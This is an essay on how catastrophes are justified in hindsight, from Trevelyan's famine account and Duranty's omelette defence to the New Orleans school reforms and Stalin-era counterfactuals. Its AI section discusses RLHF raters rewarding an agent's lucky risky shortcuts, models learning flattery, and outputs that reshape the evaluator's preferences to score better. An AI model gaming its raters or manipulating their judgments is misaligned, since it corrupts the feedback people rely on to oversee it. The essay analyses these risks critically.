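# Hindsight rationalization of catastrophes and the judging of AI outcomes

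## What it means to rationalize a catastrophe in hindsight

Hindsight rationalization means describing a past harm as necessary, deserved or beneficial, for reasons that people found or accepted only after it happened. Charles Trevelyan, a British civil servant, did this on a large scale when he saw the Irish famine of the 1840s as the work of Providence. A smaller and more recent case involves the schools of New Orleans.

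Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded about 80% of New Orleans. *Tropical Cyclone Report* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown), the National Hurricane Center's official account, put the deaths across all the affected states at 1,392. That autumn Louisiana took control of nearly all the city's public schools. They eventually became charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently managed. In January 2010 the US education secretary, Arne Duncan, told a television interviewer that the hurricane was "the best thing that happened to the education system in New Orleans". He argued that the system had already been a disaster and that it took a storm to make the community demand better, according to the transcript published in *Duncan on Katrina* (Maxwell, 2010). Within days Duncan called this "a dumb thing to say". Paul Vallas, who ran the state's school district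 in the city, saw no need for an apology and held that reform before the storm "was going nowhere", as *Duncan's Katrina Remarks Spark Debate in New Orleans* (Zehr, 2010) reported.

### Denial, bias and rationalization

People who rationalize a catastrophe in hindsight admit that it happened. In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) sorts denials by what they reject. Literal denial asserts that an event did not happen. Interpretive denial admits the event but gives it a softer name, such as "transfer of populations" for a forced expulsion. Implicatory denial accepts the facts and their usual description but refuses the moral or political consequences. Hindsight rationalization is closest to implicatory denial, under which Cohen includes justifications. It goes further than shrugging at a loss, however, because it counts the loss as a gain, as when someone calls a massacre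 cleansing.

Cohen also allows that an implicatory denial may be perfectly justified, and so may a hindsight rationalization. The definition depends on when people came up with the reasons, not on whether the reasons are good, so calling a verdict a hindsight rationalization does not refute it.

Rationalizing a catastrophe in hindsight is easy to confuse with two errors that psychologists have measured in experiments: hindsight bias, studied since the 1970s, and outcome bias, studied since the 1980s. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, when the fair standard is what the decision-maker knew at the time. In the New Orleans case, someone who now thinks a state takeover was bound to follow the flood is probably showing hindsight bias. Someone who thinks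 Louisiana was right to dismiss every teacher because test scores later rose is showing outcome bias. Neither view implies that the flood itself was for the best. That is a different judgment, and outcome bias doesn't apply to it because nobody decided on the hurricane.

### Four claims inside "it was worth it"

The sentence "it was worth it" packs together four claims, which call for different kinds of evidence:

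1. The good result is real.
2. The harm caused it.
3. No milder course would have brought it.
4. The gain outweighs the loss to the people who bore it.

There is now fairly strong evidence that schools in New Orleans improved. In 2010 Vallas's staff could point to a rise from 37% to 58% in the share of schools rated academically acceptable, but Zehr noted that a proper comparison was impossible because the old single district had split into several groups of schools with fewer pupils. *The New Orleans Post-Katrina School Reforms* (Harris and Carroll, 2025) summarizes studies that compare the city's pupils with similar pupils in districts that had no such reforms. Test scores rose by 11 to 16 percentiles relative to those districts, high school graduation rates by 3 to 9 percentage points and college graduation rates by 3 to 5. Most of the gains peaked around 2015 and have since levelled off.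 Part of Duncan's verdict turned out to be right, though he gave it well before this evidence existed.

The case that the harm caused the result depends on two claims: that the storm made the reforms possible, and that the reforms raised the scores. The second claim is better tested. *Did a Hurricane Trigger Educational Improvement?* (National Education Policy Center, 2025) recounts critics' objections that many families never came back, so the schools were teaching a different population, and that the schools also received much more money. Harris and Carroll tested for the change in population and still credit the reforms with the vast majority of the improvement, though they concede that a 13% rise in spending probably helped. The first claim is a judgment about politics. Duncan thought the community had needed waking up. Shannon Jones, who directed an education institute at Tulane University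 in the city, told Zehr that people had already cared about their schools before the hurricane, and that now they had resources.

The claim about milder courses looks weaker. Louisiana had built its system of test-based accountability in the 1990s and passed a charter school law in 1995. In 2004 it created the Recovery School District, a state body that could take over failing schools, and five New Orleans schools had gone to it before the storm. After the storm, the legislature widened the criteria so that any school in the city below the state average qualified for takeover. It could have passed that law without a flood. Whether it would have is harder to say, and Vallas plainly thought not. But saying that nobody was going to do anything gentler is different from saying that nothing gentler was possible, and it is partly a complaint about the people in charge.

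Deryugina and Molitor (2020) followed people in New Orleans on Medicare, the US public insurance for the elderly and disabled, and estimated that Hurricane Katrina raised their eight-year survival by 2.07 percentage points, even after counting those it killed. Kaestner (2020), in *Did Hurricane Katrina Reduce Mortality?*, disputes that the evidence supports this. Even if the estimate is right, Deryugina and Molitor attribute most of the gain to people moving to regions with lower death rates, and people can be helped to move without a hurricane.

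The remaining question is whether the gains outweighed the losses, which test scores cannot settle. The pupils who gained were mostly not the people who died or the teachers who lost their jobs. Duncan's remark was about the education system alone, and a statement issued the same week called the hurricane a "devastating tragedy". Strictly, Duncan asserted something like the first three claims, but many listeners took the remark to mean the fourth.

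### How a later verdict can go wrong

Knowing how a decision turned out can distort how we judge it. After the storm, while local leaders were scattered around the country, officials redesigned the school system quickly and with little input from residents. They labelled teachers as unqualified without evaluating them individually. A reader who first sees a chart of rising scores will be inclined to call this decisive, but the same actions would look reckless if scores had fallen. Although the scores are good evidence of whether the reforms worked, they are poor evidence of whether the officials took proper care. They count for a little when nobody can reconstruct what the officials knew.

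Hindsight judgments also leave out many of the people a disaster harmed most. The dead can't be asked, and people whom it ruined or drove away are hard to find and seldom asked. Duncan's statement cited what people had said during visits to New Orleans, and in the interview he praised students who had come back to school there after months away. Those are the views of people who returned. According to the American Economic Association, about a quarter of the surviving residents in Deryugina and Molitor's sample had still not moved back after eight years. Careful research has the same difficulty. Harris and Carroll compare working conditions before and after the reforms using a 2014 survey of 323 teachers who had taught in the city before Katrina and then went back to teach there. These teachers reported a better school culture, but the sample did not include those who lost their posts and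 never returned.

Tracie Washington, a lawyer who advised several of the charter schools, told Zehr she suspected that anyone who sees a silver lining in such an event has never been a victim of one. That is too sweeping. Maxwell, who spent a week of every month in the city during the 2007–2008 school year, met long-serving educators who saw the storm as a kind of fresh start but were angry to hear outsiders say so.

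The hardest problem arises when the event has changed the people who judge it. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes a small-scale version of this problem. It defines rationalization as inventing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and observes that people often adopt these inventions. In one experiment it describes, researchers tricked participants into believing they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. Their approval of the choice was sincere, but it was no evidence that the choice was good, because they had never made it.

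A changed evaluator is a person whose values or beliefs have shifted in this way because of the thing they are judging. A flood or a war has far more power to cause such a shift than a trick in a laboratory. Harris and Carroll note that the old New Orleans schools had low test scores but also had strong cultural ties to the community and promoted Black collective identity. A child who started school in 2006 has no memory of that and may not miss it. Louisiana was already judging schools by test scores in the 1990s, so the gains under the reforms can't be the only reason the city came to care about scores. There is no comparable baseline for how pupils feel about their schools, because Harris and Carroll have no student surveys from before the storm.

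### Learning or rationalizing

The earlier judgment isn't necessarily the better one, because later judges know more, and some of what people dreaded turns out to be harmless or good. Opponents of the New Orleans reforms feared that charter schools would increase segregation. Harris and Carroll found that segregation by race and income did increase in the high schools, but they found no strong evidence of an increase in the elementary schools. One could also expect closing a failing school to hurt its students, but those in elementary and middle schools ended up doing at least as well as they would have otherwise. Someone who opposed the closures in 2006 and supported them in 2016 may have changed their mind because of the results.

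Cushman defends even rationalization proper. Much of human behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which carry useful information that conscious reasoning lacks. An infant who instinctively pulls back from a ledge may then conclude that heights are dangerous. That conclusion is true, although it was not the reason for the movement. Cushman says the defence holds only if the process behind the behaviour is itself adaptive. Natural selection shaped the infant's reflex, but no comparable process makes hurricanes or famines good for the people they hit. So the argument may well cover what survivors learn from their own conduct in a disaster, but it gives little support to the idea that the disaster served a purpose.

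Learning and rationalizing are hard to tell apart because both can lead a person to say, "I see now that it was for the best." One rough test is whether the judgment would persuade someone who still holds the speaker's old values. If the speaker has learned a new fact, such as the graduation figures, that fact should also sway such a person. If the judgment persuades only people whose values the event changed, it is much weaker evidence that the event was for the best. The test is imperfect because some goods, perhaps literacy, are hard to appreciate before one has them.

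### Why the problem carries over to AI

Developers of AI systems depend on verdicts of this kind, because much of what they want from a system has no formula. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is an introduction. In outline it has four steps:

1. The AI model produces two or more outputs for the same request.
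2. People compare the outputs and mark which one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each output a score.
4. They then adjust the first model, over many rounds, so that it produces outputs with higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

The usual formula in the third step gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two outputs' scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of comparisons should favor A. The formula models only preferences, so whether A was true, or good for the person who asked, affects the scores only to the extent that raters noticed and cared.

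Researchers disagree about how far this leads models astray. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, claims that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were more validating on average. But the effect was small, and it was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter users because raters prefer flattery.

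Later verdicts are a worry even without flattery, because each fault in the Katrina verdicts has a counterpart in training. A rater who sees that an AI agent's risky shortcut happened to work may reward it, and training will then make such shortcuts more common. The raters are people a company hired or users who stayed, not the third parties whom an output harms. An output can also change the person who rates it. Ordinary RLHF is not very exposed to this because a comparison that takes a minute leaves little time for it, but the exposure grows when the rating comes after months of use. The training goal then contains what researchers call an influence incentive, meaning that changing the evaluator becomes one way to score better.

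Some researchers deliberately want to rely on judgments made afterward, because people often regret what they wanted in the moment and sometimes come to endorse what felt like a sacrifice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes a condition called reflective endorsement. In this condition, τ is the whole course of a person's dealings with an AI system, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it. The condition limits D(τ; θ_T), the dissatisfaction with τ that the person feels when looking back from θ_T. But τ helped to produce θ_T, so D can be low either because things went well or because the dealings changed the preferences that would have made the person object, and D does not distinguish between these cases.

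Replacing the raters does not remove the dependence on human judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the same doubts about every setting that treats human judgments as the truth, including tests of finished models and the use of AI judges (models that rate outputs in place of people). The doubts also apply to constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the model, because people have to choose the principles and may readily endorse abstract ones they have never seriously considered.

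One exception is training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as the newest type of post-training. A change of opinion can't affect whether a mathematical proof passes the checker. But no computer can check whether a new technology has been good for a city's schools, or for the people who lost their work to it. If a government decides this by asking the public ten years later, living with the technology may have changed how people judge it.

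## Historical documents that present mass harm as necessary or purifying

Written verdicts on past harm are easier to check because their dates help readers work out what the writers knew at the time. Some famous ones sound like hindsight, but their writers could only guess the outcome. In *The Irish Crisis* (1848), Charles Trevelyan declared how posterity would judge the Irish famine while people were still dying of it. Other writers praised wars and expulsions that had barely begun.

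### Trevelyan and the Irish famine

Trevelyan, the Treasury's assistant secretary and highest-ranking civil servant, supervised famine relief in Ireland. In January 1848 he published his account of the famine anonymously in the *Edinburgh Review*, a journal close to the governing Whig party, and a book under his own name followed later that year. The government approved the text, but Gray, in *Was the Great Irish Famine a Colonial Famine?*, considers the tone and argument unmistakably Trevelyan's. Gillissen writes in *Charles Trevelyan, John Mitchel and the historiography of the Great Famine* that an English reader would have concluded that the famine was over and that Britain could be proud of its part in it. Trevelyan was knighted in April 1848.

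Charles Trevelyan began *The Irish Crisis* (1848) by conceding that nobody could yet fully appreciate what had happened in the Irish famine. In the next sentence he offered to review it anyway, "with the calm temper of a future generation". He predicted that posterity would trace to the famine "a salutary revolution in the habits of a nation" and see that God had brought "permanent good out of transient evil".

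Trevelyan treated the famine as an event of 1847, the year just ended, but it lasted longer than he supposed. Few people had planted potatoes that year, and when the small crop escaped the blight, he took it as a sign that the crisis had passed. The crop failed again in 1848. According to Gray's *The triumph of dogma: ideology and famine relief*, widespread destitution lasted beyond the summer of 1849, and more than a million people died in five years.

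Trevelyan had also reached his conclusion well before he published it. On 9 October 1846, at the start of the worst winter, he wrote to the Irish landlord Lord Monteagle that "the cure has been applied by the direct stroke of an all-wise Providence". After fifteen months of mass death, he ended the 1848 article with almost the same phrase, the main change being the addition of "all-merciful": "a direct stroke of an all-wise and all-merciful Providence".

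Trevelyan says little about the dead in his account. George Poulett Scrope, a geologist and member of Parliament, complained that a stranger could read all hundred pages without learning that several hundred thousand people had perished in Ireland. Trevelyan did report that mortality on the voyage to Canada had risen twelvefold, and he named thirty Catholic clergymen who died in Britain of fever caught while visiting the sick. But he also counted among the hopeful signs for Ireland that small farms left empty "owing to death, or emigration" had merged with neighbouring farms. He asked what lessons "we have purchased at so heavy a cost", although most of the suffering had fallen on other people.

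In his article, Trevelyan repeatedly credited the government with providing loans, food and employment, and attributed the suffering to Providence. Yet policy caused some of that suffering. A clause in the new poor law denied relief to anyone occupying more than a quarter of an acre, so hungry families had to give up their land to eat. Gray calls the law a charter for clearing tenants off estates. Trevelyan listed the rule among the law's provisions and, some forty pages later, welcomed the disappearance of smallholdings without connecting the two.

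Officials with access to the same reports disagreed with Trevelyan at the time. Lord Clarendon, who headed the Irish administration, had written in August 1847 that the Irish deserved "to be left to their fate". Experienced administrators in Dublin changed his mind, and by December 1848 he was complaining that Trevelyan and the chancellor of the exchequer, Charles Wood, "sit coolly watching and applauding" what they called natural causes. Edward Twisleton, a senior poor law official, resigned in 1849 because he thought the policy amounted to extermination. The Irish nationalist John Mitchel later made the most famous statement of the charge: "The Almighty, indeed, sent the potato blight, but the English created the famine." Mitchel went too far in believing that Ireland had grown plenty of food and that exports had caused the starvation. Later research on trade and calories has undermined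 that part of his case.

Trevelyan's religion alone does not explain the policy. Many people in the 1840s believed that God had sent the blight, but Gray shows that they drew different conclusions. Some Protestants saw it as a punishment for tolerating Catholicism, while Quakers and others saw it as a call to charity. Robert Peel, prime minister until June 1846, tied the blight to the case for abolishing tariffs on imported grain. Trevelyan and Wood belonged to a group Gray calls moralists, who blamed Irish poverty on the failings of every class, including landlords, and welcomed the famine as a chance to reform them all by economic pressure.

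The moralists prevailed partly for political and financial reasons. The government of Lord John Russell, Peel's successor, was weak and divided, a banking crisis hit in October 1847, and many British voters resented paying for Ireland. Charles Read puts almost all the blame on pressure from the London money markets. Robin Haines, a biographer of Trevelyan, argues that he was not an evangelical believer in Providence and that others have exaggerated his influence. The private letter of 1846 is some evidence against this, since Trevelyan wasn't writing it to impress the public. Read's argument may explain why the Treasury spent so little, but it doesn't explain why anyone called the result a cure. Gray concludes that ministers knowingly put moral and economic aims ahead of lives, without intending genocide.

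Later judges of the famine knew far more than Trevelyan did, but they disagreed about it, and their own politics and religion shaped their views. Gillissen's survey of later histories includes a poor law inspector who in 1896 still treated Trevelyan's account as essential reading, and a scholarly volume of 1956 that found little evidence of deliberate evil by those in power. The historian Mary Daly admitted in 1995 that she had played down the deaths and the government's responsibility because she did not want to help the Irish Republican Army's cause. In 1997 a statement in the name of the prime minister, Tony Blair, acknowledged that London had "failed their people". An Irish priest, Timothy O'Herlihy, offered a Catholic version of Trevelyan's argument in 1947, suggesting that the famine had served a providential purpose by scattering emigrants who spread the faith abroad.

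### Duranty and the price of Soviet industry

The usual defence of Soviet collectivization, the forced merger of peasant farms into state-controlled ones, is that it paid for industry. Joseph Stalin told factory managers in February 1931 that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind its rivals and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Walter Duranty, the *New York Times* correspondent in Moscow, gave foreigners the best-known version of this defence. He used the proverb "you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs" in a poem that the paper's magazine printed in September 1932, and again in a news report during the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions of people.

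*Russians Hungry, But Not Starving* (Duranty, 1933) replied to Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist who had just walked through villages near Kharkov, in Ukraine, and reported famine. "To put it brutally", Duranty wrote on 31 March, "you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs". He compared the Bolshevik leaders to a First World War general who orders an attack with heavy casualties in order to impress his superiors, and added that their fanaticism made them even more indifferent to casualties.

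That comparison is hardly praise on its own, but its effect depends on the rest of the article, where Duranty insisted that there was "no actual starvation", only "widespread mortality from diseases due to malnutrition". In Stanley Cohen's classification of denials, Duranty denied the event, gave it a milder name and excused it in one report. The three do not fit together well, because if nobody had starved, there would have been little to excuse with the proverb.

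Duranty also did not mention that the shortage came about because the state was taking grain from the villages, although he reported that the army and the big cities had enough to eat. He blamed the novelty and mismanagement of collective farming, and a conspiracy by Feodor Konar, an agricultural official whom the government had executed for sabotage. In that article he treated the hunger as one of the sacrifices involved in building socialism. A week later he cited rising industrial output as proof that the food shortage was less serious than people believed.

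He too looked to the future, but instead of the thanks Trevelyan had expected, he predicted that "the present difficulties will be speedily forgotten" if the next harvest was good.

Readers in 1933 could have learned about the famine from other reporters. On the day Duranty's report came out, a London evening paper published *Famine Rules Russia* (Jones, 1933), which described a Moscow factory worker shouting at his Communist son that the workers were starving. Four days earlier, the *Guardian* had published Malcolm Muggeridge's second article on the famine (*Malcolm Muggeridge on the Holodomor*, 2022). In May, the *New York Times* printed a reply from Jones.

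Some of the journalists who attacked Jones may not have believed what they wrote. Spartacus Educational's *1932-33 Soviet Famine* quotes Eugene Lyons, an American news agency correspondent, on how the Moscow press corps agreed on phrases that "damned Jones a liar". Lyons said in their defense that the authorities would otherwise have made their work difficult. His account describes the group and doesn't establish what Duranty himself thought. But it shows that journalists can excuse mass death in print to keep their jobs, as well as because they believe the deaths were necessary.

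### War as hygiene, 1909 and 1914

The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti glorified war as "the world's only hygiene" in his manifesto of Futurism, an artistic movement devoted to speed and machines. The manifesto appeared on the front page of the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* on 20 February 1909, five years before the First World War began. Marinetti named no enemy or war aim, and he did not say whom the war would kill. The newspaper printed a note leaving him full responsibility for his "singularly audacious" ideas. He reused the slogan as the title of a book in 1915, while he was campaigning for Italy to enter the war.

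In November 1914, Thomas Mann, already one of Germany's leading novelists, published an essay for educated German readers called "Thoughts in Wartime" in the literary monthly *Die neue Rundschau*. He recalled that writers had felt the outbreak of war as purification, liberation and an immense hope, and he described the peace before it as rotten and crawling with vermin. By the time the essay came out, the war had killed several hundred thousand soldiers, but Mann was writing about Germany's moral condition and hardly mentioned their deaths. The French novelist Romain Rolland attacked the essay within weeks from Switzerland. Mann's brother Heinrich, also a novelist, answered it indirectly in 1915 with an essay on Émile Zola, the French writer who had defied his own government.

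Marinetti wrote before the war and Mann wrote near its beginning, so neither was rationalizing in hindsight. Their texts belong here because they show that the idea of a cleansing catastrophe was circulating before there were any results to justify, so people who later looked for meaning in the war did not have to invent that idea.

Living through the First World War affected Marinetti and Mann differently. Marinetti fought, was badly wounded in 1917, and went on praising war. In 1922 Mann publicly backed the democratic republic that followed Germany's defeat, though he insisted that he was taking back nothing essential.

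### Conquest and the society built on it

Defenders of conquest often point to what the conquerors built. In December 1830 President Andrew Jackson asked Congress what good man would prefer a forest with "a few thousand savages" in it to a republic of cities and farms with twelve million happy people. He was defending the Indian Removal Act, which he had signed that May. Senator Theodore Frelinghuysen had spoken against the bill over three days, the Cherokee had petitioned against it, and the House had passed it by only 102 votes to 97. Jackson left the petitioners' view out of his comparison. Several thousand Cherokee died in the removal of 1838–39, known as the Trail of Tears.

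Winston Churchill made a harsher version of this argument in 1937, in evidence to a royal commission on Palestine. Satia (2020), in *We All Think History Will Be on Our Side*, quotes him denying that "a great wrong has been done to the Red Indians of America" or to Aboriginal Australians, on the grounds that a stronger race had taken their place. Churchill treated the replacement itself as the justification, whereas Jackson had at least pointed to the happiness of the new population.

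A recent dispute on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, concerned a much more qualified defence. Habryka wrote *Democracy is worth it* shortly before the United States turned 250 in July 2026, for people wondering when to abandon their own flawed projects, including AI projects. The post was meant to balance the previous day's *do not conquer what you cannot defend*, which many readers had taken as a warning against gathering power. Habryka picked the colonization of North America as a hard test case, listed the Trail of Tears, smallpox, looting and rape, and concluded that "it was still worth it".

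Habryka's argument is narrower than that sentence suggests. Habryka agreed that the settlers should have behaved far better, that opponents might have done the most good by holding them to account, and even that stopping the first settlers might plausibly have been best. But Habryka argued that anyone who had to choose between ending the American project and letting it continue should have let it continue. Habryka's reasons were that the United States had been the main stronghold of liberal government for two centuries, and that there was no apparent way to get comparably good results without taking the land. Asked what would have reversed this judgment, Habryka suggested a country that had kept slavery, or one that had crushed the Native population at full strength rather than after accidental epidemics had weakened it. Habryka made the post less exuberant after a reader objected to the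 American exceptionalism of the first version.

Commenters attacked the argument from several directions:

- Most of the people who might have said the experiment was not worth it are dead, along with their families.
- The conquerors' own values supply the standard of success. One commenter imagined a superintelligent AI that killed every American and installed robots convinced that they loved the new flag. The robots might write similar essays.
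- The worst acts bought nothing. Slavery and the Trail of Tears held back the freedom and prosperity that supposedly redeem them.
- A Native American of the time, asked whether colonization was in their interest, would have had good reason to say no.

Habryka answered the charge about values by saying that one can ask people which society they would rather switch to, and that many would choose the modern United States. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks societies can't be compared at all, but it doesn't show that what happened was "worth it". As another commenter pointed out, it may still have been wrong to bring about a better state of the world.

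The objection that the atrocities bought nothing seems to me the most damaging, because Habryka largely accepted it.

"Worth it" can apply only to harm that was needed to produce the good result. Habryka considers the taking of the land necessary, but whether a democracy could have developed through trade, treaties and slower settlement instead is a counterfactual question. One commenter offered a better way to speak of such cases. A friend of a brilliant doctor who was abused as a child would be glad she survived, but would not tell her the abuse had been worth it.

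### The recurring moves

Four justifications recur in these texts. Authors describe the harm as a cure, attribute it to an impersonal force, treat the victims as a loss to be weighed against the benefits, and appeal to later generations to confirm that it was for the best. Few authors use all four.

| Text | Harm as cure | What causes it | The victims | Later people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, 1830 | Removal will civilize the tribes | Tribes have simply "disappeared" | A few thousand "savages" | Twelve million happy citizens |
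| Trevelyan, 1848 | A "sharp but effectual" remedy | Providence | A heavy cost | Posterity will approve |
| Marinetti, 1909 | Hygiene | War itself | Absent | Not used |
| Mann, 1914 | Purification | War itself | Almost absent | A hope for Germany |
| Duranty, 1933 | Not used | Mismanagement, saboteurs and ruthless leaders | Broken eggs | They will forget |
| Habryka, 2026 | Not used | Settlers, openly | A cost, listed item by item | People who would choose to live there |

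The medical language treats the country as the patient instead of its people. In Trevelyan's account, Ireland is sick and then recovers, which makes it easy to miss that the Irish who died did not. Describing the harm as a cost has a similar effect, because a cost normally falls on the person who gets the benefit. Appeals to the judgment of later generations are convenient because nobody can question those people yet, so an author can decide in advance what they will say.

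A claim that uses these moves can still be true. Surgeons do harm patients in order to cure them, and some terrible events had no human cause. Habryka's post also shows that a writer can name the perpetrators, list the crimes and still conclude that the result was worth it.

### Did historical thinking license the harm?

The historian Priya Satia traces the problem beyond wording to the belief of Enlightenment philosophers that history follows a divine plan in which even evils lead to good. In her account, statesmen who shared this belief could do things they knew to be dubious and leave the judging to later generations. She cites the Victorian jurist Henry Maine, who wrote after Britain had crushed the Indian rebellion of 1857 that the British had a duty to rebuild what their power "unwillingly destroys". J. R. Seeley, a historian of the same period, called history "the school of statesmanship",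 and Satia argues that it taught statesmen to suppress their feelings about the destruction of whole peoples. She would rather people did what is right by ordinary standards now, and cites in support Mohandas Gandhi and the British historian Herbert Butterfield, who located the purpose of life in the present.

Trevelyan fits her description closely. He was writing the history of an event he was still administering, and imagining that future generations would approve helped him present a failing policy as a success.

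The Irish case also counts against Satia's argument. People who wanted more relief and people who wanted less both believed in a providential plan, so that belief can't have settled the matter alone. Satia grants that the same outlook gave courage to Martin Luther King Jr. and the congressman John Lewis, who expected history to bend toward justice. Conquerors have also justified conquest without any theory of progress. From 1513, Spanish commanders in the Americas read out a document that demanded submission on the present authority of the pope and the crown, and threatened war and enslavement for refusal. Governments that plan a vaccination campaign or a dam also have to weigh future effects somehow. Satia's own essay ends by suggesting that attending to the present "might even make better history in the end", which is a prediction about consequences.

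An appeal to the future is dangerous when it replaces evidence about the present, as it did for Trevelyan, who had reports of starvation. King could hope for a better future without overlooking anyone's death. The danger also seems greater when the person making the appeal has power over the people who will suffer.

### How far the documents go

These texts show that people as different as a British treasury official, an American president and an Italian avant-garde poet have used similar language to describe mass harm as necessary or purifying. The texts are poor evidence of how often people do this. Historians and polemicists quote them because they are extreme, and most people who lived near a catastrophe left no opinion of it in writing.

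Counts of atrocities do not show how often perpetrators later justified the harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists fanatical ideology as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but that count covers what motivated the perpetrators, and it leaves out famines that its compilers judged accidental. Someone can kill for land and only later say that it was for civilization, or kill for an ideal and never defend it afterwards.

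The wording also can't show whether the writer was right. Some of Trevelyan's claims were sound, including his warning that a population living on potatoes had nothing cheaper to fall back on when the crop failed. Others were badly wrong, such as his expectation that the famine would complete the union of Ireland with Britain. Gray notes that Irish nationalists took the deaths as proof that the union was bankrupt, and most of Ireland left it in 1922. Records of wages, land and food are needed to judge whether the survivors ended up better fed and better paid, and whether anyone had to starve for that to happen.

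## What economic history says about whether the harm was needed

Calling a harm necessary is a claim about what would have happened without it. Walter Duranty used the proverb about omelettes and eggs to imply that there would have been no Soviet industry without the harm. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, but economists can estimate it.

Testing such a claim means comparing the actual path of output, wages or consumption with an estimated path for the alternative. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Was Stalin Necessary?*, writes the difference in year t as Δ_t = log Y_t(observed) − log Y_t(alternative), where Y is output. A positive difference means that the harmful course produced more than the estimated alternative, but it doesn't show that the harm was necessary. Fernández Salguero separates four claims: that output grew fast, that it grew faster than under plausible alternatives, that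 such growth required exceptional compulsion, and that only Stalin could have achieved it. Data can help test the first three, with less certainty for each successive claim, but can't establish the fourth.

### A model of Stalin's industrialization

In 1928 agriculture employed 87% of Soviet workers but produced only 48% of output. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) calculates that moving a tenth of the workforce out of farming would have raised output by 34% if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. The New Economic Policy, which began in 1921, had left peasants free to sell their crops. Stalin replaced it with five-year plans, forced collectivization and compulsory grain deliveries. By 1940 about 30% of the labour force had moved out of farming.

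To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, used a model with two sectors, agriculture and everything else. Both sectors use capital and labour, and farming also needs land, which is in fixed supply. Households must have a minimum amount of food. With nothing in the way, workers would leave the farms until one more worker was worth the same to consumers in either sector:

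(U_M / U_A) × (F_M / F_A) = 1

Here U_M and U_A are the benefit to consumers of one more unit of manufactured goods and of food, and F_M and F_A are the extra output from one more worker in each sector. In real economies the left-hand side is rarely 1. Economists call the difference from 1 a wedge, and it can reflect monopolies, legal barriers to moving, or a government that sets prices. Other wedges measure obstacles to investing and to moving capital between sectors.

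The comparison had four steps:

1. The economists measured the wedges and the productivity of each sector in 1885–1913 and in 1928–1940. Productivity here means the output obtained from given amounts of capital and labour.
2. They projected the Tsarist economy forward from 1913 with its wedges and productivity trends unchanged.
3. They extended the Soviet economy beyond 1940 with the wedges of the late 1930s, on the assumption that the Second World War never happened.
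4. They expressed the difference in welfare as a percentage of consumption: the uniform change that would leave a household indifferent between the two paths.

Such a model doesn't naturally apply to the Soviet Union, which had no free market. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the economists explain that they calculated which distortions would make a market economy perform as the Soviet one did. They call some of their assumptions generous to Stalin, such as letting Soviet productivity grow at the Tsarist rate after 1940.

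They made similar comparisons with a Russia that changed as Japan did after 1913, and with one that kept the New Economic Policy. The table gives the estimated effect of Stalin's policies on welfare relative to each alternative.

| Alternative history | 1928–1940 only | Consumer born in 1928 | Consumer born in 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsarist trend | −24.1% | −1.0% | +16.5% |
| Tsarist trend, starting with the capital Russia really had in 1928 | −10.1% | +5.3% | +16.9% |
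| Japan's path | −41.3% | −31.0% | −22.7% |
| New Economic Policy, slow productivity growth | −3.7% | +0.2% | +3.2% |
| New Economic Policy, faster productivity growth | −9.8% | −20.1% | −27.7% |

### How the verdict flips

Compared with the Tsarist trend, Stalin's policies look disastrous up to 1940 and beneficial afterward, in the same model with the same data. The later gain comes mostly from lower barriers to investment and to leaving the land, but the losses fell on people who lived through the 1930s. In the model's peaceful version of history, most people surveyed in 1980 would have been among those who gained.

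The consumer born in 1928, who lives through both periods, is a mathematical device that lives forever and receives the average consumption of everyone alive. The 1% loss calculated for this consumer doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't measure the loss to a peasant child who was born in 1928 and starved in 1933.

That 1% also depends on where the comparison starts. The projected Tsarist economy has far more capital in 1928 than Russia really had, because the projection leaves out the revolution and the civil war. This head start accounts for about 14 percentage points of the 24% loss up to 1940, so a loss remains in those years even without it. But when both economies begin with the actual capital of 1928, the 1% loss becomes a gain of 5.3%. Stalin's policies therefore show a small loss compared with a Russia that had no revolution, and a small gain compared with Tsarist policies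 applied to the damaged economy of 1928.

The result also depends on other assumptions. If Soviet productivity after 1940 had followed its 1937–1940 trend, the consumer born in 1928 would have lost a further 4.5%, approximately. If capital and labour substitute for each other less easily than in the main model, the loss rises from 1% to 4.8%.

None of these figures includes the harm done by repression. Cheremukhin and colleagues gave their imaginary Tsarist Russia the same population as the real Soviet Union. With land fixed, fewer people means more output per person, and they did not want deaths to count in Stalin's favour. As a result, the deaths do not count as a loss either. Zhuravskaya and colleagues put the deaths from the famine of 1932–33 at 7.9 million, the midpoint of estimates from 5 million to 10.8 million. They also count about a million political executions between 1922 and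 1952, and nearly 1.6 million deaths in the labour camps from 1930.

The later journal version leaves out the welfare figures. In a 2014 draft of that article, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues say they deliberately avoided the subject because any welfare calculation has to "take a stand on the costs of the lives lost". The abstract of the published 2017 article gives no welfare estimate, and Zhuravskaya and colleagues, one of whom also worked on it, confirm that it compares output per head. The 24%, 16% and 1% are therefore estimates from a working paper, which the journal article does not repeat or withdraw.

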